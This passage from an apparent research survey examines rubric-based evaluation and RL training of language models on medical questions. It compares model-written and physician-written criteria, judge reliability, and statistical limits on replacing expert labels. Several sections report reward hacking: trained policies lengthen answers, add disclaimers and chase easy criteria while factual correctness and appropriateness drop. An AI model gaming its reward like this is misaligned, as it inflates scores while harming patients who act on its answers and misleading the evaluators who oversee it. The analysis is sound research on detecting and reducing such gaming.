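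A fair comparison would cut the same amount of text for some unrelated reason and count the expert criteria lost that way. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much such a control can matter. They compared edits to models' prompts with a baseline of paraphrases that changed the same amount of text. Against that baseline, only 5 of 120 tests on one set of medical prompts still found a significant effect. Skalnes and colleagues report the size of their edits but no control of this kind.

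The single-criterion edits are less exposed to this problem. Those that made an answer fail a criterion left it at 92% of its original length, and the asymmetry remained. But they changed about 60 words, compared with about 30 for the edits that made an answer pass, so some of the problem remains.

The same experiment provides a baseline. Skalnes and colleagues also checked whether an edit for one expert criterion changed the result on other criteria in the expert rubric. This happened for 53% of the criteria that the answer first met and 29% of those it first failed. The asymmetry appears even within the physicians' rubrics, where a model's ignorance can't be the cause. The items a good answer still lacks seem to be more independent of each other than the items it already has.

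This baseline doesn't fully explain the model's lower figure for criteria the answer first failed. Among criteria the answer first met, 43 to 53% of the model's changed a grade on the expert rubric, close to the 53% for the experts' own. Among those it first failed, the model's figure was 13 to 18%, about half of the experts' 29%. The comparison is rough, since criteria within a rubric aren't supposed to overlap, but it suggests that the model's ideas for improvement are further from the physicians' than its basic criteria are.

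### Whether the model lacked knowledge

Missing knowledge isn't necessarily the cause of the divergence here either. If the model simply knew less than the physicians, their criteria should include most of its own and add more. Meeting the physicians' criteria should then satisfy many of the model's unmet ones, but it barely did. Each rubric included criteria that the other left out, as might happen if two writers had equal knowledge but different priorities. However, a writer who lacked knowledge and filled the space with unnecessary requirements would produce the same pattern.

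The choice of answers may also exaggerate the disagreement. GPT-5.6-Terra is a strong model, so there is a fair chance that anything it left out of an answer was optional. The model-written criteria it failed would then include unusually many odd or unimportant requests, and the expert criteria it failed would include unusually many personal preferences of individual physicians, so neither group would overlap much with other criteria.

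As with RubricBench, a second human rubric for each question would help settle this. If meeting one physician's criteria also raised the score on another physician's by only about 11%, Opus-5 would be doing as well as a second physician. Models do diverge from one another when they write rubrics separately. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that agreement between evaluating models averaged only about 0.22 to 0.25 when each wrote its own rubric with relevant knowledge supplied, and rose to about 0.59 when they reused the same rubrics.

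The gain depends on the editor's knowledge as well as the rubric writer's. To satisfy a criterion like "states a safe starting dose", the editor, GPT-5.6-Terra, has to supply a dose, and if the dose is wrong, the expert's criterion stays unmet. A better-informed editor could get a larger gain from the same rubric. A criterion that states the fact depends less on the editor's knowledge than one that only names the topic.

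Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, with a much weaker answering model, Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 254 HealthBench questions, a larger model compared the small model's answer with a rubric and listed changes. The small model then made only those changes and was not allowed to add medical facts of its own. A separate judge scored the revised answers on the physicians' criteria, on which the original answers had averaged 59%.

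| Source of the changes | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own critique, with no rubric | 5.5 |
| Rubric by GPT-4o | 6.7 |
| Rubric by a system that first looks up medical sources | 9.2 |
| The physicians' own rubric | 15.2 |

Model-written criteria improved weak answers by the physicians' standard, which fits the idea that the model's and the physicians' criteria share the basics. But answers revised with GPT-4o's rubric scored only 1.2 points higher than answers revised without a rubric, so most of the improvement may have come from asking for a revision.

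In the last row, the revision used the physicians' criteria and still recovered only 15 of the 41 missing points, or 37%. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's rubric recovered about 16%. A realistic ceiling for the gain can therefore be far below 100%, which makes Opus-5's 11% look less poor, although the scoring and the models differ too much for an exact comparison.

It is also unclear how far the result extends. Skalnes and colleagues found the same asymmetry with most other answering models, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. They used 105 questions, so they could easily have missed a modest gain for DeepSeek. They also left out HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations where answers have more room to improve. In *RubricsTree*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised eight models' scores on that subset by 19 to 66% of their starting values, by showing the models general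 health criteria or using the criteria to guide a revision. But experts had curated those criteria. Model-written criteria might help more on hard questions if answers still miss basics, or less if only a specialist would notice what they miss.

### Why overlap and correlation missed it

Common measures of rubric quality did not reveal the asymmetry. Skalnes and colleagues tried the overlap measure from *RubricRAG*, in which a language model rates how similar two criteria are, and found an overlap of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell to 0.1 with a stricter prompt that accepted a match only if one criterion logically implied the other. Both versions give a single score for the whole rubric, which doesn't distinguish requirements the answer already meets from those it still lacks.

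When Skalnes and colleagues split the model-written criteria by whether the answer met them, those it met scored about 4.5 for similarity to their closest expert criterion, on a scale from 0 to 9, and those it failed scored about 3.5. This is consistent with the results of the edits, but a one-point difference would not on its own suggest that meeting the failed criteria is nearly useless by the expert's standard.

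A deeper problem with correlation is that researchers calculate it from existing answers. Strong models tend to write answers that are accurate, complete and clear, and such answers score well on almost any sensible rubric. Scores from two rubrics can therefore agree closely even if the rubrics have few specific requirements in common. An edit made to satisfy one rubric changes only what that rubric requires, so the agreement can disappear. Skalnes and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores in which the correlations are 0.95 and 1.00, but edits toward the model's rubric raise the expert score by only 12.5 percentage points.

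*RubricRAG* also tests whether a rubric scores a physician's answer above a deliberately bad one, which a model writes by following a rubric for a different question. Even under the physicians' own criteria, the physician's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time, so a rubric's failure on this test is weak evidence against it. The method also doesn't reliably produce bad answers. When GPT-5 was given an irrelevant rubric in this way, its answers met only 13% fewer expert criteria than usual.

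### Detecting bad answers and improving good ones

A rubric can be good at one job and poor at another, so a single ranking of rubric writers would hide differences between them. A hospital that already uses a medical chatbot may want a warning if an update makes its answers worse. For that, the rubric score should drop when quality drops, and only then. All three writers did reasonably well at both. DeepSeek's scores responded most to a drop in quality: when an answer failed the expert rubric, the share of criteria met fell about 10 points more on DeepSeek's rubrics than on the other two writers'. A developer trying to improve an already good chatbot needs a rubric whose unmet criteria are worth meeting, and Opus-5 did best at that.

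The success at detecting bad answers was with large declines in quality, since the edited answers had failed a whole rubric. Chen, Maiga and colleagues tested smaller declines by making one clinically important change to copies of good HealthBench answers, such as removing a warning sign or giving the wrong urgency of care. With GPT-4o's rubrics, the judge scored the original higher in only 30% of pairs and gave a tie in 69%. Without any rubric, it preferred the original in 19%. The model's criteria helped, but the judge still missed most of the harmful changes, possibly because no criterion mentioned the detail that had changed.

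Showing the writer some strong answers first may improve the rubric. The writers in the interventional transfer experiment saw only the conversation, so they couldn't know which requirements a good answer would already meet. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a model revised healthcare rubrics after comparing pairs of answers. Pairs of merely good answers more often led to basic corrections, such as a penalty for an obvious mistake, while pairs of excellent answers more often led the model to split a complex criterion into parts or demand stricter verification. A rubric needs finer distinctions like these once an answer has the basics right, but they improve it only if the writer draws them in the right place.

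## What happens when a model is trained on model-written criteria

Interventional transfer edits a finished answer once to suit a rubric. Training changes the model that writes the answers, and repeats the change hundreds of times. At each step, the training algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues use, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares the rewards that the judge gave the policy's 16 answers to a question:

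advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only score differences within the group matter, so a criterion that all 16 answers meet, or all fail, has no effect on the policy. A criterion that states the right dose can help only if at least one of the answers contains that dose.

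Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies small differences in reward. If 15 answers get the same reward and one gets more, that answer's advantage is about 3.9 whether the difference is 0.5 or 0.01. So once the policy reliably meets the main criteria, minor ones can determine what it learns next.

### Weak and strong writers

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria. In the four runs below, GPT-4o-mini judged each training answer on a scale from 1 to 10. The runs differed in whether the judge was given model-written criteria and whether a reference answer was used. When a reference answer was used, the judge saw it in the run without criteria, but only the model writing the criteria saw it in the run with them.

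| | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Criteria written without a reference answer raised the score 8 points above the worst of these runs. Showing the judge a reference answer with no criteria did almost as well. The paper describes the criteria as significantly better, but the difference is 0.3 points. Using both gave the best result, a gain of 12 points. The separate gains add up to 16, so their benefits seem to partly overlap. Both show the judge what an answer to the particular question should contain.

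Training on the physicians' own criteria gave 34.8%, slightly less than training on the best model-written criteria, even though the test also used physicians' criteria. A difference of a point or so could easily be chance, since elsewhere in the paper a run with nearly the same description scores 37.2% instead of 35.9%.

In another experiment, six models wrote criteria without reference answers.

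| Writer | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B | 31.1% |
| o3-mini with reference answers | 35.9% |

Qwen-7B is from the same family as the policy and the same size, so it probably had little more medical knowledge. Its criteria still produced two thirds of the gain over a bare rating. The policy had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and much of what it had to learn may have been basic, such as answering the whole question and saying when to see a doctor. Criteria for such things take little expertise to write. The judge may also have contributed knowledge, since it gave one overall rating and could mark down a wrong dose that no criterion mentioned. But the same judge had achieved only 23.9% without criteria, so its knowledge wasn't enough by itself.

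On the other hand, no writer without reference answers matched the one that had them. The best comparison is between o3-mini with and without reference answers, where having them added 3.5 points. The run with them appears to be the earlier one, which used 3,500 training conversations, while the runs without them used about 4,000, so more data didn't close the gap. A reference answer supplies facts, but it also shows which points a good answer should make, and models often get that wrong even when they know the facts.

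These models are all old now. With current models, the criteria writer would know far more medicine, but the policy would also have the basics before training. Its remaining improvements would be in the areas where model-written and expert criteria agree least.

### How RubricHub's criteria were written

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write rubrics for about 110,000 questions. These models draft criteria from each question and a reference answer. A model then merges the drafts, compares two high-scoring answers, and adds stricter criteria to tell them apart.

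Training on these rubrics raised Qwen3-14B's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 66.2. Training on simple rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without reference answers raised it to 60.9. Using reference answers and a set of principles for good rubrics added 2.9 points, merging drafts from several models added 1.2, and making the criteria stricter added another 1.2. A version of the model that was first trained on selected answers reached 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2.

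One of the published rubrics shows what the stricter criteria can look like. It covers a case in which a patient's foot turns red when he puts it on the floor, some time after ankle surgery. The rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points. An answer earns 10 points for listing the warning signs that need urgent attention, 10 for using and defining the exact phrase "dependent rubor", 8 for a disclaimer with the sentence "I am an AI assistant", and 7 for a section headed "What to Expect Next". A doctor who explained the redness well in plain words would miss the last three criteria, which are worth 25 points together.

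Li and colleagues also left out criteria that subtract points for mistakes. Including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. Leaving them out may have been sensible for the score, but the resulting rubrics mostly cover what an answer should contain, with little about what it should avoid.

### Judge error and incomplete criteria

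*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical and science criteria. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. With rubrics, it can happen because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet. It can also happen with a perfect judge, if a bad answer can meet the criteria.

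To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. If the panel and the training judge apply the same rubric and disagree, the training judge is probably wrong. If the panel's preference changes when it judges without the rubric, the rubric is probably missing something.

For judge error, they compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited:

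exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the newly credited progress was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21% in medicine and between 19 and 28% in science.

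The better judge did not solve the other problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, panel judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, may explain this reversal.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
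| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The fall in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than a less knowledgeable model. The judges' instructions base this rating on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long, so they could contain more errors even if each statement was as reliable as before. Mahmoud and colleagues' other analysis roughly fits this explanation. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria asking for content tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient would still have more false statements to act on.

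The instructions also say that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer, which favors the original model. Judges "without the rubric" still had general standards, including that medical claims be accurate. That accuracy standard is a deferring criterion, and the judges, three of the strongest models available at the time, could supply the knowledge it requires.

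### Whether the writer's ignorance was to blame

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 of the criteria by what they check. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that require an answer to include something, only 3.6% to criteria that check whether its content is correct, and 5% to criteria that forbid something. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 28% to 43%, while the share for all other criteria fell from 52% to 50%. The biggest gain, from 26% to 60%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer without any knowledge of the patient's problem.

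Gaps in the writers' medical knowledge probably don't explain the decline. Almost half of the weight was on criteria that state specific facts, for example that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro helped write the RubricHub criteria, and Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the judges. Its rating for factual correctness fell by 1.1 points, more than that of either other judge, so it could recognize errors that the criteria it had helped write did not penalize. A writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every false claim that a policy might add to them.

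Physicians' criteria have a milder version of the same problem. In HealthBench, 76% of the weight is on content that should be present and 22.5% on correctness and prohibitions. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the same two models on HealthBench questions, the panel preferred the trained model in 68% of non-tied cases with the physicians' criteria and 43% without them. This shows that the criteria missed part of the decline, but not that training on them would have caused it, since the model hadn't been trained on them.

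Ignorance could still have played a role, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not check whether the facts stated in the criteria were true, and a panel that faithfully applies a false criterion will reward the false answer. Writing useful penalties also requires knowing which mistakes a model is likely to make. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" criteria from their model-written rubrics, the trained policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that these criteria were too vague to catch real mistakes, because anticipating such mistakes often takes human expertise. If so, the rubric writers lacked knowledge of how answers go wrong more than knowledge of medicine.

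### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how the criteria are added up. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics, and its answers were scored on two sets of physicians' criteria from HealthBench. "Coverage" uses the criteria written for each conversation, while "appropriateness" uses a smaller set of consensus criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

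Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and made the answers about four times as long. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One of those criteria is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The size of the drop depends on the judge. When the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. But two judges who compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a stable preference. The HealthBench scores reported by Gunjal and colleagues and by RubricHub are closer to measuring coverage than to measuring appropriateness, so the answers in those earlier results may also have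 become less appropriate.

When the score is a weighted sum, raising the probability of meeting a criterion by 0.1 adds the same amount to the expected score for any two criteria of equal weight, however hard the improvement is to make. A reminder to drink water can therefore make up, in the score, for a wrong decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance.

The incentive was visible before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how edits to the untrained model's answers in 300 clinical cases changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

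The proposed remedy, ProRubric, has a model sort the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria and an answer has an even chance of meeting each of the first three. Meeting the fourth then adds an eighth of the group's weight on average, compared with a quarter under the ordinary sum. If the answer is certain to meet the first three, meeting the fourth adds the full weight. This encourages the policy to complete a group rather than collect easy points from every group.

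| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one general criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
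| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric plus the general criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, and neither did giving critical criteria more weight. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and this required no new knowledge from whoever wrote them.

The general criterion is even better evidence of what a model can write without subject knowledge. It asks the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It is the same for every question and requires no medical knowledge, so any of RubricHub's writers could have written it, yet it recovered 8 of the 28 lost points. Some of this gain comes from training on nearly the same thing the test measures, since the physicians' consensus criteria overlap heavily with it.

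The remedies leave a large gap. Even the model trained with ProRubric and the general criterion ends 11 points below the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can still raise the total, and the trained model's answers are still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The gap therefore comes partly from how the scores are combined and partly from what the criteria leave out. The failure clauses fill some of those omissions.

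The damage also depends on the task. In creative and professional writing, training with the ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and both judges preferred the trained model. In science, appropriateness fell by 11 points, and the judges disagreed about which model was better. A long answer is worse for a parent with a sick baby than for someone who wants a survey of a research field.

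### Why training magnifies an omission

RubricHub's criteria did no such harm when Li and colleagues used them only to select finished answers. GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest on the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* then trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the selected answers. The trained model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, 12 points above the untrained model. The gain probably came mostly from the quality of GPT-5.1's answers, since a flawed rubric can do little damage when it only chooses among six good ones.

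An omission from a rubric can be harmless in a one-off evaluation, where strong models usually write accurate, focused answers anyway, but training can amplify its effect. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and none of them penalizes false claims. A correct answer meets six, and a longer one with a false claim meets seven. In an evaluation, the rubric misranks one pair of answers, but in training the longer answer gets the higher advantage, so the policy writes more answers like it. The highest-scoring of the next 16 answers may be longer still. Because false claims never lower the score, the reward does not discourage them.

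The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues went through 12,519 questions five times with 16 answers each, about a million graded answers in total. But harm doesn't take that long to appear. In a repeat of the Qwen3-4B experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

Most of the rubrics in RubricHub have similar omissions. The same few models wrote them with the same instructions, and the dataset leaves out penalties throughout. A policy can therefore learn one habit, such as adding more content and a disclaimer, that raises its score on thousands of questions. If the omissions differed from rubric to rubric, their effects might partly cancel, because a habit that raised the score on one question would fail on the next.

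*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about generic criteria such as "well-organized". Once a policy finds an easy way to satisfy one, like opening with a neat list, it earns the same points at every step and on every question. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical criteria with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to HealthBench Hard. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Both judges used the same physicians' criteria, so the gap comes from judging rather than from omissions in the criteria. But it shows how a flaw can do little damage early in training and a lot later, with no sign of the damage in the training judge's score.

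Their remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all 16 answers so that their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then works only some of the time. With about half of the criteria ignored, Claude's average score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. The science score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. Ignoring criteria at random makes the listed ones harder to exploit, but it can't add a requirement that the writer left out.

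## What the judge must know to apply a criterion

In the medical training runs, a weak judge often gave credit for criteria that the answers did not meet. Remedies include using a more knowledgeable judge and wording the criteria so that the judge needs less knowledge.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an accounting question that shows how much the wording matters. A business leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The task is to explain how the lease affects the business's financial statements for 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases.

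IFRS 16 normally puts a lease on the balance sheet, but it permits a simpler treatment for low-value items like these. The business can spread the total cost evenly over the two years:

(3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000) / 2 = 10,500 per year

10,500 × 9/12 = 7,875 for the nine months in 2023

It has paid only $3,000 of this so far, so it also records the other $4,875 as owed.

Suppose one answer gives an expense of $7,875 and another gives $3,000, the cash paid. To apply the deferring criterion "applies IFRS 16 correctly", the judge has to know the rule. A judge who thinks a business records an expense when it pays the bill will pass the wrong answer and fail the right one. A judge who has never heard of IFRS 16 can grade both answers correctly with the fact-stating criterion "gives a 2023 expense of $7,875".

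If an answer says "$875 a month from April" without giving the total, the judge still has to see that this is the same amount. The simpler treatment is optional, so an accountant could defend an answer that puts the lease on the balance sheet. A judge who knows only the criterion would fail that answer.

### Questions the judge can't answer

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers for Krumdick and colleagues, spending about an hour on each pair. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the six models then judged the answers. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the ones it got right from the ones it got wrong.

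The judges had no rubric. Judging without a reference answer is much like applying the single deferring criterion "is correct". A reference answer gives the judge facts, as a fact-stating criterion would. The table shows agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, human reference |
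|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions they couldn't answer, all five judges did little better than chance without a reference. One might suspect that answers to hard questions are hard for anyone to grade, but the same judges graded the same answers fairly well once they had a reference. With references, even the small Qwen model agreed with the annotators more than GPT-4o did without them. (Kappa also depends on how many of the answers are correct, so comparisons between the left and right halves of the table are less reliable than comparisons within each half.)

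These results are discouraging for deferring criteria. Models often recognize facts they can't recall, so a judge might recognize a correct answer it couldn't produce. Judges showed little sign of this when grading one answer at a time. On questions they couldn't answer, GPT-4o and Llama did somewhat better when choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer, with kappas of 0.30 and 0.39, but Phi-4 was no better than chance. Many of the questions require calculation, and their answers may be harder to recognize than a name or a date.

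In another condition, the judge used its own answer as the reference. This is close to what happens when a model writes criteria that state facts without help and then applies them. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement in pairwise choices rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't.

A reference can come from a model as long as it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement across the five judges was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own references, which people had confirmed were correct. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake. Unchecked references can easily contain mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the references that MT-Bench supplied for the 40 math and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning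 in 15 of those references.

All these judges date from 2024 or early 2025. A current model could answer more of the questions and would need references less often, but it might be no better at judging responses to the questions it still can't answer.

### When the judge disagrees with the criterion

A criterion that states a fact helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving judges false references. They took questions from four datasets, replaced each correct answer with a different one, and asked 13 judges whether sentence-long answers matched the reference. The task requires no knowledge of the subject, since the judge only has to compare two texts.

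These are the percentages of correct verdicts on science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same type, such as one person's name in place of another's.

| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The most severe problem was that judges rejected answers that matched the false reference. The drop in accuracy nearly disappeared when the substituted reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, which shows that the judges were capable of the task but failed to set aside their own beliefs.

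Lee and colleagues call this a "fundamental limitation", and worked examples, more detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step did not resolve it. But their results suggest that the limitation is shrinking. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary version, and GPT-5 lost only 2. Random replacements are an extreme test, since many are absurd. With plausible false references, which are more like a wrong dose in a rubric, GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1% and GPT-5 from 99.4% to 98.1%.

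Whether a judge should follow the criterion depends on whether the judge or the criterion is right. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges occasionally overrule a wrong reference and grade the answer correctly. A judge that knew the range of published bicarbonate doses might accept 390 mEq despite a criterion that specifies about 150. A judge that follows instructions as closely as GPT-5 did probably wouldn't. As judges get better at following criteria, the writer's mistakes will affect the grades more consistently.

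A reference can also be true but incomplete, like a criterion that allows only one of two permitted accounting treatments. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined 26 answers that were labeled wrong in a dataset but that their annotators found factually correct. Judges with only the dataset's references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that also had retrieved facts.

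Feng and colleagues then built a grader that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise uses a short note based on Wikipedia. In a test on new answers, this grader took an average of 0.08 points off correct answers, while three judges given only the references took off 0.16 to 0.20. It gave wrong answers an average of 0.07 points, compared with 0.03 from the strictest of those judges.

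A rubric writer could do something similar for the lease by asking for "an expense of $7,875, or a correct alternative that IFRS 16 permits". This is fairer to good answers, but the second half is a deferring criterion, so the judge again needs to know accounting.

### Broad criteria in a specialist field

Many rubrics contain broad criteria such as "coherent" or "informative". Applying these to a technical text can require a lot of knowledge. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models from 2024 wrote criteria for four datasets: two of chatbot responses, one of news summaries and one of summaries of biomedical papers. Each model then scored the texts on its own criteria twice, once with scored examples in the prompt and once without.

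Across the five models, the two rounds of scores agreed on average 75 to 76% of the time for the chatbot responses and 63 to 64% for both kinds of summary. The average correlation between rounds was lowest for the biomedical summaries, at 0.56, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 for the other datasets. Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own criteria less reliably when the task depends on knowledge.

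This is weak evidence about specialist knowledge, because the news summaries, which require no biomedical training, had the same low agreement. GPT-4o's two rounds also agreed on 92% of the biomedical scores, its highest figure on any dataset. Even high agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct, since a judge can give the same wrong score in both rounds.

The comparison with human scores is more informative. When the models applied the datasets' human-written criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for chatbot responses, around 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. Because people wrote these criteria, the drop can't be explained by a model lacking the knowledge to write them. Noisy human scores could explain some of it. But a judge that can't follow a biomedical paper will also struggle to see whether a summary covers the important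 findings, however good the criterion is.

### How many expert labels a judge can replace

If a judge makes mistakes, experts can grade a small sample of the same answers, and their grades can be used to correct the judge's average score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much expert work this can save.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are correct. Experts grade a random sample, and the judge grades the sample plus a very large number of other answers. One way to combine the verdicts is:

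estimate = judge's average on the other answers + average of (expert verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

The second term removes the judge's bias. A refined version gives less weight to the judge when its verdicts are a poor guide to the experts'. The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the two sets of verdicts:

labels needed with the judge / labels needed without it ≥ 1 − ρ²

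Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can do better than this. They also show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then save at most half of the expert labels, however many answers it grades.

The proof assumes that every verdict is either right or wrong, that the experts' sample is random, and that the method has no model of which questions the judge tends to get wrong. We can read the result as a limit on weak judges only if we also assume that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Otherwise the judge's agreement rate and the model's accuracy aren't comparable measures of ability.

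An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge agrees with the experts on 900 of the answers. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, so its 100 mistakes are all correct answers it marks wrong. It passes 800 answers and rejects 200, half of which are correct.

The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p). Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, the 800 passed answers add no variance because they are all correct. Half of the 200 rejected answers are correct, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average over all answers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The ratio 0.05/0.09 is about 56%, so a developer who needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs about 556 with it.

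The same reasoning works for any error rate e below one half, as long as the judge makes as many mistakes as the model. The judge rejects a share 2e of the answers, and half of those are correct. The remaining variance is 2e × 0.25 = e/2, compared with e(1 − e) at the start. The ratio is 1/(2(1 − e)), which approaches one half as errors become rare but never falls below it. The full proof shows that the saving is no larger if the judge makes more mistakes than the model, or if its mistakes are divided between correct and wrong answers in any other way.

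A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the experts 90% of the time here, but it would save no labels. So a high agreement rate, which developers often cite in support of a judge, doesn't guarantee any saving. In tests on MT-Bench and on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a judge could save less than half of the labels, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

Without any correction, a weak judge can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and grades other models by its own answers. A model that gets the same 80% right, plus half of the rest, agrees with the judge on 90% of the questions, because both get 80% right and the same 10% wrong. A perfect model agrees with the judge on only 80%, so it ranks lower.

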